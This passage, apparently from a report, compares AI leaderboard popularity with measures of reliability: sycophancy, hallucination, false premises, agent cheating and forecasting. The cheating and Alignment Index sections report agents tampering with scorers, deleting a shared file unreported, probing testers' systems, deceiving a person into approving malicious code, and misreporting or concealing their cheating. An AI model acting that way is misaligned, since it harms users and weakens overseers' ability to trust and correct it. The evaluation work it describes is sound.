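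Human approval may still have had an indirect effect, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger models that had already gone through preference training. In all three open models' preference data, the chosen answers were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters may not behave like the much larger ones most people use.

The preference data themselves look less biased than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices, including votes from Chatbot Arena. People preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

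This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that training can increase or reduce agreement with errors, depending on the question. It also means that removing human ratings would not remove sycophancy. In one model Yang and colleagues tested, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a later training stage that used automatically checkable rewards instead of human preferences.

Approval is a fair measure in matters of taste. If someone asks for a funny wedding toast and likes the result, the model has done most of what they wanted. But a developer may train the same model on ratings of wedding toasts and of tax advice, and approval is a much weaker measure of the quality of tax advice. Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the human reward but subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false claim. This wouldn't change how toasts are rewarded, but it requires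 software that can reliably tell when an answer endorses a claim, and a chatbot could learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

### Sycophancy in current models

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies, including some available in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They sent each one 60 standard messages in which a user leaned towards one side of a decision. On average, every model raised more arguments for the user's side than against it. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024, despite fears that competition would make models increasingly flattering.

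Developers have begun to measure sycophancy in real use. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to detect signs such as undeserved praise or a failure to push back, and found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations. The share was 25% when the topic was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own model, but the results are consistent with Cheng and colleagues' concern about personal disputes.

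The 9% is compatible with the finding that all 102 models were sycophantic, because Anthropic counted only conversations that crossed a threshold, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured any tilt towards the user's side. A slight tilt may be harmless.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two sycophancy tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures things like whether a model validates users and accepts their view of a personal situation. Someone choosing a model for homework help could therefore need a different test from someone choosing one for marriage advice.

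## How popular models score on measures of reliability

An AI model can be capable without being reliable. Capability is what a model can do, such as solving a hard physics problem or repairing a program. Reliability also depends on whether the model admits when it doesn't know something and reports a failed task as failed. Votes track capability fairly well, at least among models that differ a lot. They track reliability less closely, and how closely depends on the kind of failure.

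### Capability

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the ranking from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, with seven benchmarks that involve no voting. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as an aggregate measure of language model capability. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means two rankings put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

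| Benchmark | Subject | Models compared | Unadjusted votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
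| LiveBench | Mixed questions | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.72 means that the higher-ranked of two random models also has the better Epoch score about 76% of the time. That falls to about 63% with a correlation of 0.4.

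These percentages apply to pairs drawn from the whole list, which includes both small open models and the largest commercial ones. Most buyers choose among a few leading models, and votes are less useful for that choice. If the candidates' arena scores are only a quarter as spread out as the full list's, the 76% falls to about 58%.

Style control, which adjusts for formatting, lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance. The test covered only the 38 models with a matching Epoch score. That excluded GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on Compar:IA's public leaderboard when users switched style control on or off.

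Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking agreed slightly better with Arena's, at 0.79 across 49 models. French voters and Arena's international voters therefore seem to want similar things, including some that benchmarks don't measure.

Giving people the answers they prefer can mean using less capable models. Fradkin and colleagues simulated software that collects answers from ten models and shows each user the one that best suits their tastes. The simulated users preferred the selected answers to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, 65% of the time. But the models that wrote the selected answers averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

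A model's share of all usage is another popularity signal. Fradkin and colleagues cite research by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis that found no single AI model dominates across uses. A large overall share is therefore weak evidence that a model is best for a particular job.

### How much the choice of model matters for one answer

More capable models give more accurate answers on average. In the Arena data that Fradkin and colleagues studied, a model's benchmark index correlated at 0.66 with its average accuracy, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 10. Among the 20 models with the most answers, the averages ranged from 6.5 to 8.8.

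Differences between models explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the other 91% was among answers from the same model. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between the models' averages and about 2.9 points among a single model's answers.

Suppose someone asks one question each of two models whose average scores are 0.9 points apart. If scores were normally distributed, the better model would give the more accurate answer about 59% of the time. Even for the best and worst of the 20 models, the figure would be only a little over 70%. These percentages are rough because real scores bunch near the top of the scale, so many pairs would tie.

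The 9% probably understates how much the choice of model matters. Some of the variation within a model comes from the AI judge's mistakes, and some from the questions, since every model does better on easy ones. Users can choose a better model, but they can't make their questions easier. Still, a high average is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right, and a tenant who asks the top-ranked model about a lease may get one of its bad answers.

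### Votes and false claims

In July 2026, Arena published an analysis that checked its own votes against the accuracy of more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Arena picked the comparisons at random, split the answers into single claims and kept those that a web search could settle. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true.

About 87% of the claims in the ordinary text arena were true, and 89% in the arena for models that search the web. Text answers averaged five claims, so if errors were independent, about half of answers of that length would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). Search answers averaged nearly ten claims, and about 69% of them would contain a false one. Errors probably cluster in the worst answers, so the actual shares are likely to be lower.

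Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's preference score and its factuality. If that correlation were 0.2, for example, a model in the top half for preference score would have a 56% chance of being in the top half for factuality, compared with 44% for a model in the bottom half. This is a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

Most of the top models lost points when Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rose or held steady, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Preference scores had been climbing at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's factuality had also improved steadily.

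Arena offers two reasons for the mismatch. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, but voters dislike refusals. A long answer full of facts may look thorough and win votes, but each extra fact is another chance to be wrong. Claims about law and government were less accurate than those in any other field, which matters because few users can check them.

One limit of the analysis is that it compares the average truth of the claims in each answer, not the number of false ones. An answer with two false claims out of 20 therefore beats an answer with one false claim out of four, even though it contains more false claims. Another limit is that the checkers were AI systems, though Arena calibrated them against a set of verified examples.

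Arena now lets users combine preference and factuality in one ranking, with a default weight of 25% for factuality. Users have to switch this on under the leaderboard's filters, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*. Otherwise, the text leaderboard ranks models by preference.

### Guessing instead of declining

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, measures what models do when they lack an answer. Its test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and allows a model to decline. The *hallucination rate* is the share of questions the model could not answer correctly on which it guessed:

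hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran at their maximum effort setting, while Google's ran at "high".

These rates are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, rather than as a share of all its answers. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, while another answers 50 correctly and has a rate of 4%. The first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second gives two, so the first is right 72% of the time when it answers, compared with 96% for the second. The first gives more correct answers, but someone who cannot check the answers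 may be better off with the second.

A model can score well on overall capability and still guess often. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's main index in late October with 58 points, and Gemini 4 Argon had 50, but avoiding hallucinations counts for only 5% of that index. If the index is a weighted average, cutting a model's hallucination rate from 59% to 4% would add less than three points.

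Among these four models, Arena's voters favoured the ones that guess less. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon ranked first and second for text, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. But four models from three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Google makes both of the models with low rates, so those rates may reflect one company's training methods.

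This order also seems to contradict Arena's fact-check, in which OpenAI's models did better than Google's. One reason is that Arena published its analysis before the Gemini 4 models joined its rankings. Another is that Arena checks claims from everyday conversations, where a model that knows a lot seldom needs to guess, while the hallucination rate is calculated only from questions that the model gets wrong or declines to answer.

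Suppose model A answers 95% of a user's questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest instead of declining, while model B answers 90% correctly and gives false answers to 50% of the rest. A gives false answers to about 3% of all the questions and B to 5%, even though A has the higher hallucination rate. A user should therefore give more weight to accuracy if most of their questions are easy, and to the hallucination rate if they are obscure.

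Hallucination rates can change quickly between versions. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol within a week. Artificial Analysis found that the newer model's hallucination rate was 54%, down from 60%, and its accuracy was eight points higher. In October, the firm revised its questions, removing some that had become too easy or were public, so rates from before and after are not strictly comparable.

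### Accepting a false premise

A model can also mislead someone by answering a question that makes no sense. *BullshitBench*, a test by Peter Gostev that Arena published in March 2026, has 100 questions that use real terms from law, finance, medicine, physics or software in meaningless ways. For example, a question might ask how changing the font of a company's accounts should affect its depreciation schedule, and a reliable advisor would reply that the font should have no effect.

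Three AI judges classified each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena reports that the share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and Anthropic's models took the first 11 places. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%.

Gemini 3 Pro, which voters had ranked first in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in January 2026, failed to push back clearly on about half of the nonsense questions. Mistral Large pushed back on only 2% of them. A version of Mistral Large ranked third in Compar:IA's unadjusted votes, though Arena may have tested a different version.

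Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer instead of questioning the premise. A user who turns on a "thinking" mode for an important question may get a more elaborate answer even when the question has no valid answer.

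The scores depend partly on what counts as pushback. Ashita Orbis argues in *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, that the test rewards outright refusal and so measures style of reply as well as the ability to spot nonsense. A model gets credit only for partial recognition if it points out the flaw and then tries to answer what the user probably meant, although some users would find that reply more helpful.

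Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that came first, was also one of the three judges. In separate research, Arena found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The other two judges came from OpenAI and Google, and the three agreed about 80% of the time. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain a lead of 91% to 48%, but it could have affected the order of models with similar scores.

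### Cheating on tasks

People increasingly use AI models as agents that carry out tasks, and an agent can fail by cheating. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios, which it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

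Cheating here includes tampering with the software that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

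GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) cheated even more often.

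The small differences among the top models mean less than the large differences in the ranking. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. A rate of 62.8% is equivalent to always cheating in nearly 16 scenarios.

The companies ranked differently in an earlier British test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had to find hidden codes in simulated computer systems. All five cheated at least once, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. All three OpenAI models had higher rates than either Anthropic model.

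The British institute tested older models on harder, more specialised work, so both results can be right. OpenAI may also have improved its training since then. Either result could mislead a buyer who treats it as a general rule about a company.

The British test also covered whether models report their own failures. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either. A user who sees only the finished work would usually have even less evidence of cheating, and could vote for a model that cheated.

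The table sets these measures beside Arena's text ranking for late November 2026.

| Model | Arena rank | Hallucination rate | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 11% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 4% | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | – | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 50% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | – | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Outside the top ten | 59% | 0.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate and the highest hallucination rate in the table. A company that wants an agent to manage its files and a student who wants dates for an essay would therefore have reason to rank these models differently, but they could not learn this from Arena's rank.

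### The case of Gemini 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the sharpest contrast between votes and reliability. In early September 2026 it was eighth in Arena's text ranking, 13 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, voters would have preferred it to Claude Fable 5 about 48 times in 100. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* reports that three months later it came last of the 20 models in Gray Swan's cheating test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra came first.

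The two results may not be for exactly the same system. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the model as added on September 2 at its "High" setting, and Gray Swan may have used another. The September rank may also have been based on only a few days of public votes.

Even if the versions match, the tests measured different behaviour. Arena's text voters compare written answers, so they could not see what the model would do with shared storage or a scoring program. They may have been right that its answers were nearly as good as the leader's.

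One case like this shows that a model near the top of Arena can be unreliable, but not that popular models generally cheat more. The worst of 20 models will sometimes rank high by chance. Gemini 4 Neon, also from Google, ranked higher on Arena in November and cheated in 8.0% of runs. Estimating the likelihood ratio would require Arena scores and cheating rates for all 20 models, at matching settings, and probably for many more.

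### Arena's Alignment Index

On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares how 27 models behaved in 90,000 sessions where people gave agents real work. Arena describes an agent as a model together with the software and tools that let it act. The index counts false attributions, unauthorised actions such as deleting files without permission, and false reports of finished work, such as claiming to have run a check that the agent never ran.

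Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and found that newer generations of models did better. Of the three, only Claude Opus 5.5 was near the top of Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated November 22. It ranked second with 1,380 points and GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 13th with 1,241, both at maximum effort, while Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15. The index combines signals such as whether the agent completed the task and whether users praised it or complained. Claude Opus 5.5 was also well ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol in Arena's overall ranking of agents (*Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*).

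An agent that scores well for staying within its instructions is not always among the best at the work itself. The rankings may differ partly because the Coding Index is six weeks newer. Still, a user who praises finished work may never learn that the agent skipped a check, which is the kind of failure the Alignment Index counts.

Grok 4.7's results show how much the choice of test matters. It was among the best models on Arena's index but cheated in half of its runs for Gray Swan. Gray Swan designs scenarios to see whether an agent will cheat, while Arena's users bring their own work, much of which may offer no tempting shortcut. The tests also define failure differently and may have used different settings. Arena's result is probably the better guide to how the model behaves in everyday work, and Gray Swan's to how it behaves when cheating would help it succeed.

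Other research suggests that good behaviour does carry over from one kind of test to another. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on qualities such as honesty, robustness and not manipulating users. The 904 test scenarios put the models under pressure, for example through conflicting instructions or a user who kept pushing. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others.

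That finding is about how models behave under pressure, not how much they know or how often they guess, so it does not conflict with GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results. It is harder to reconcile with Grok 4.7's results. Those results suggest that one good test is not enough to rank models by reliability, because reliability is not a single trait, and that a buyer should look for at least one test that resembles the work the model will do.

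## What users can check before relying on an AI system

Someone choosing an AI model can get better evidence than its rank, but doing so takes more time, money or expertise. How much effort is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Scored records

A record is most useful if the advisor gave a probability with each prediction. The Brier score, the average of (p − y)², can then measure accuracy and calibration together. Suppose two advisors are both right 70% of the time, but one always claims 95% confidence and the other always claims 70%. Their expected scores are:

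Claims 95%: 0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.27

Claims 70%: 0.7 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.21

Lower scores are better, so the second advisor comes out ahead. The first does worse than someone who would score 0.25 by answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question.

Exaggeration always raises the expected score. An advisor who is right with probability q and claims probability p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Simpler measures can reward exaggeration. If the score were the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the second advisor could improve from 0.42 to 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

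Brier scores are hard to interpret because their units are squared probabilities. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) converts them to a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100%, and one who says "50%" every time scores 50%. The two advisors above would score 48% and 54%. The index differs from the share of predictions that were right, which is 70% for both advisors.

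Scores are comparable only if the advisors answered the same questions or someone has adjusted for difficulty. For example, a forecaster who predicts dry days in a desert will have an excellent Brier score because those predictions are easy.

An AI model's tone is a poor substitute for a stated probability. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, but 40% of the unhedged answers were still wrong. When a question left out something the model needed to know, the models that answered anyway were wrong 52% of the time. Only about 6% of those answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed. A tenant asking about a deposit, for example, should therefore say which country they live in.

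#### Predictions made in advance

Scoring real predictions can take months, so researchers often *backtest* a model by asking it about past events as if they had not happened yet. The model's training data may already include the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that search engines return pages containing later information even when a user restricts the search to earlier dates.

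The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a test marked in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If the model can infer the marking date, it can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the answer would still be unknown. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this.

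A vague memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model without that memory would give an event a 60% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast to 80%, halfway to certainty, the score improves to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that, in general, half of the leaked information gives three-quarters of the benefit.

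Researchers often check for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie found this check unreliable. They tested five leading models only on events after their training, which the models could not have memorised, and four still did better on the older ones, probably because their knowledge was less out of date for that period. Researchers can correct for leaks if they have a suitable comparison, such as a similar model with an earlier training date. Most users cannot do this and are better off looking for predictions published before the events.

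The record must also be complete, because advisors can hide their failures. It must be long enough to rule out luck and cover many unrelated events, because advisors can also gamble. Suppose 20 questions all depend on the winner of one evenly balanced election, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers "50%" to all of them scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who treats a single candidate as certain to win scores either 0 or 1. The average of 0.5 is much worse, but this forecaster has an even chance of ranking first.

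#### AI forecasters and human experts

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict events that have not happened yet, and compares them with *superforecasters*, people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. In one earlier ranking, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.086, where lower is better, and the best AI systems had 0.103.

By July 2026 that gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems, including entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms.

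Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, working mostly alone, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time. Many AI systems also enter, and a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

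Good Judgment also points out that an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that testers gave it. Copying a good market produces good forecasts, so this may not bother a user who only wants an accurate number. But accuracy gained by copying is no evidence that the model can answer questions that have no market, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt.

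A second contest, which used fresh human forecasts, had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The best AI forecasting systems now seem about as accurate as leading human forecasters, at least on the kinds of questions in these contests.

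An ordinary chatbot may not forecast as well as Cassi AI's system, which breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. A good record of forecasting interest rates and elections is also weak evidence that a system gives good legal advice.

### Errors weighed by cost

An advisor that answers fewer questions can be more useful if it seldom guesses. Suppose a letting agency asks two models 100 questions about tenancies:

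- Model A gives 70 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and declines 5 questions.
- Model B gives 55 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and declines 42.

Each right answer saves £10 of staff time, and a declined question saves nothing. The table shows the agency's total gain or loss.

| Cost of each wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £2, because staff notice it at once | £650 | £544 |
| £7 | £525 | £529 |
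| £100, because the agency acts on it | −£1,800 | £250 |

Model A is better if a wrong answer costs less than about £7, and Model B if it costs more. If a wrong answer costs £100, the agency would be better off with no AI than with Model A. The agency could sensibly use Model A to draft advertisements and Model B to check notice periods.

The costs also determine when a model should answer. If a right answer gains £10 and a wrong one costs £100, the model should answer only if it has more than a 91% chance of being right (100/110). If a wrong answer costs £2 instead, a 17% chance is enough (2/12).

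*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure gains nothing on average by answering (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0).

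Most tests have no such penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Guessing can only raise a model's score on such a test, so a high score may come partly from a habit that would cause problems in actual use.

Users can ask a model to answer only when its confidence is above a set threshold, but it may not follow that threshold accurately. To test this, they can give it questions with known answers and ask it to reply only if it is more than 90% sure. If clearly more than 10% of its replies are wrong, the model is overconfident.

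Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test penalises wrong answers. Its main score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. In the first results, reported in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the most questions right, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

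That score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which may not suit every user. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but it got about 22% wrong, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. If a wrong answer did more than about twice as much harm as a right one did good, Haiku would do less damage. Both models would then do more harm than good on questions this hard, and the user would be better off looking elsewhere for answers. Even under the equal weighting, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

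The best model also depended on the subject. Models from three companies led in the test's six fields, so a law firm should look at the score for law instead of the overall score.

### A test on one's own work

The most relevant test uses the user's own cases. A letting agency, for example, could use old disputes whose outcomes it knows:

1. Draw the cases at random from past files. Staff who pick cases from memory will tend to choose unusual ones. Leave out cases that anyone has published online, since a model may have learned the answers in training.
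2. Decide before the test what counts as a right answer, a harmless mistake and a serious one.
3. Give every model the same cases, with the settings and tools that staff would really use.
4. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and, if possible, give them all the same formatting.
5. Have someone who knows the subject mark them against the known outcomes.

Most of the work is marking the answers. At ten minutes per answer, comparing two models takes ten hours with 30 cases and about 67 hours with 200.

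Even 200 cases leave some uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. If s is the share of right answers, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, the 95% range is:

(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Test result | Likely true accuracy, 30 cases | Likely true accuracy, 200 cases |
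|---|---|---|
| 80% right | 63–90% | 74–85% |
| 100% right | 89–100% | 98–100% |

A model that gets all 30 test cases right could still be wrong 11% of the time. Thirty cases are enough to reject a bad model, but not to show that a dangerous mistake is rare. The common formula for a 95% margin of error, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases, is misleading here because it gives a margin of zero for a perfect score.

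Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same cases, because only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. Suppose model A gets 25 of 30 cases right and model B gets 21. Only A is right on six of the cases, and only B is right on two. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that A is better. With 200 cases and a similar pattern, the split might be 40 to 13, and a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

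Related cases add less information than unrelated ones. Ten questions about the same lease may all depend on whether the model understood one clause. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for such groups can make the margin of error more than three times as wide. If the margin were three times as wide, 200 questions would give only about as much information as 22 unrelated ones.

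Users should repeat the test when the developer updates the model, preferably with the same cases plus some new ones. Repeating the old cases shows whether the model has changed. New cases are useful because the developer may have trained on the old ones if the service uses customers' conversations for training.

This test can still mislead. Cases with known answers may be easier than the ones staff need help with, and the person marking the answers may miss the same subtle mistakes as everyone else. The test also shows little about rare failures, such as an agent deleting a shared file.

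### Outside tests and expert panels

Specialist testers can look for failures that most users could not safely or cheaply test for. But a high score may reflect memorised answers if the questions have leaked into a model's training data, so a test with private questions is usually better evidence. A model may also behave more carefully when it detects a test than in ordinary use.

Models can also cheat on tests, and successful cheating can make them look more capable than they are. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. According to AISI, cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6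 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

AISI reviews the records of its published capability tests by hand to check that cheating has not inflated the results. It cannot rely on the models' own accounts, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. A test report deserves less trust if it omits how the testers looked for cheating.

Users can also check how a tester makes money. Arena sells services to the developers it ranks, and Surge AI and Good Judgment sell alternatives to the rankings they criticise. A government institute has no product to sell, and The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* gives this as a reason to value AISI's findings. AISI found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, and that one agent invented online identities to try to trick a real person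 into approving malicious code.

AISI published these results even though the agents had been acting from its own systems, which is some evidence of its independence. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving those systems on July 28, 2026. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so agents in an office are unlikely to fail at the same rate. Public testers also depend on developers for access. For example, AISI could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in its study of cheating.

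Expert panels can catch mistakes that ordinary voters miss, but they are expensive, and larger panels are not always better. In the Metaculus contest, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question lower.

A panel's majority can be less accurate than its average member. When art professionals judged the price of a $100,000 artwork, a typical member had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Most artworks are cheap, so each expert had reason to guess low, and the vote in effect counted the same reason once per expert.

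### A better question to ask a crowd

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

The main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this vote no and expect most others to get it wrong.

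Suppose 60 people vote yes and predict, on average, that 85% of the group will vote yes. Another 40 vote no and predict, on average, that 70% will vote yes. The average prediction across the group is then 79% for yes and 21% for no. The actual no vote is 40%, higher than predicted, so the method selects no, which is correct.

The method can also side with the majority. Most respondents correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and "yes" got more votes than respondents predicted, so the method kept that answer. Weighting votes by confidence would not have solved the Philadelphia problem, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

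Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted a fairly even split, so their predictions had less chance to change the result.

An arena could use the same idea by also asking voters to predict how others will vote. Suppose 70% of voters prefer a polished but wrong answer about a lease, and the 30% who know the law choose the right one. If voters on average predict that 80% will choose the polished answer, the right answer is surprisingly popular because it gets 30% of the vote instead of the predicted 20%. Prelec and colleagues did not test the method on AI answers.

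The method needs some voters who know the answer and can guess what others will think. If nobody recognises the legal mistake, the predictions cannot reveal it. If the evidence is misleading, the answer it best supports may still be wrong. Voters could also manipulate the result by deliberately underestimating how many others will choose the answer they want to win, although a scoring system that rewards honest predictions can discourage this.

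Surprisingly popular voting takes more work than ordinary voting because people must also predict how others will vote, especially if they are ranking many options. Ten models can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders, and nobody could assign a probability to each one. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore limits the prediction to the group's top choice or a single ranking.

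### When popularity is enough

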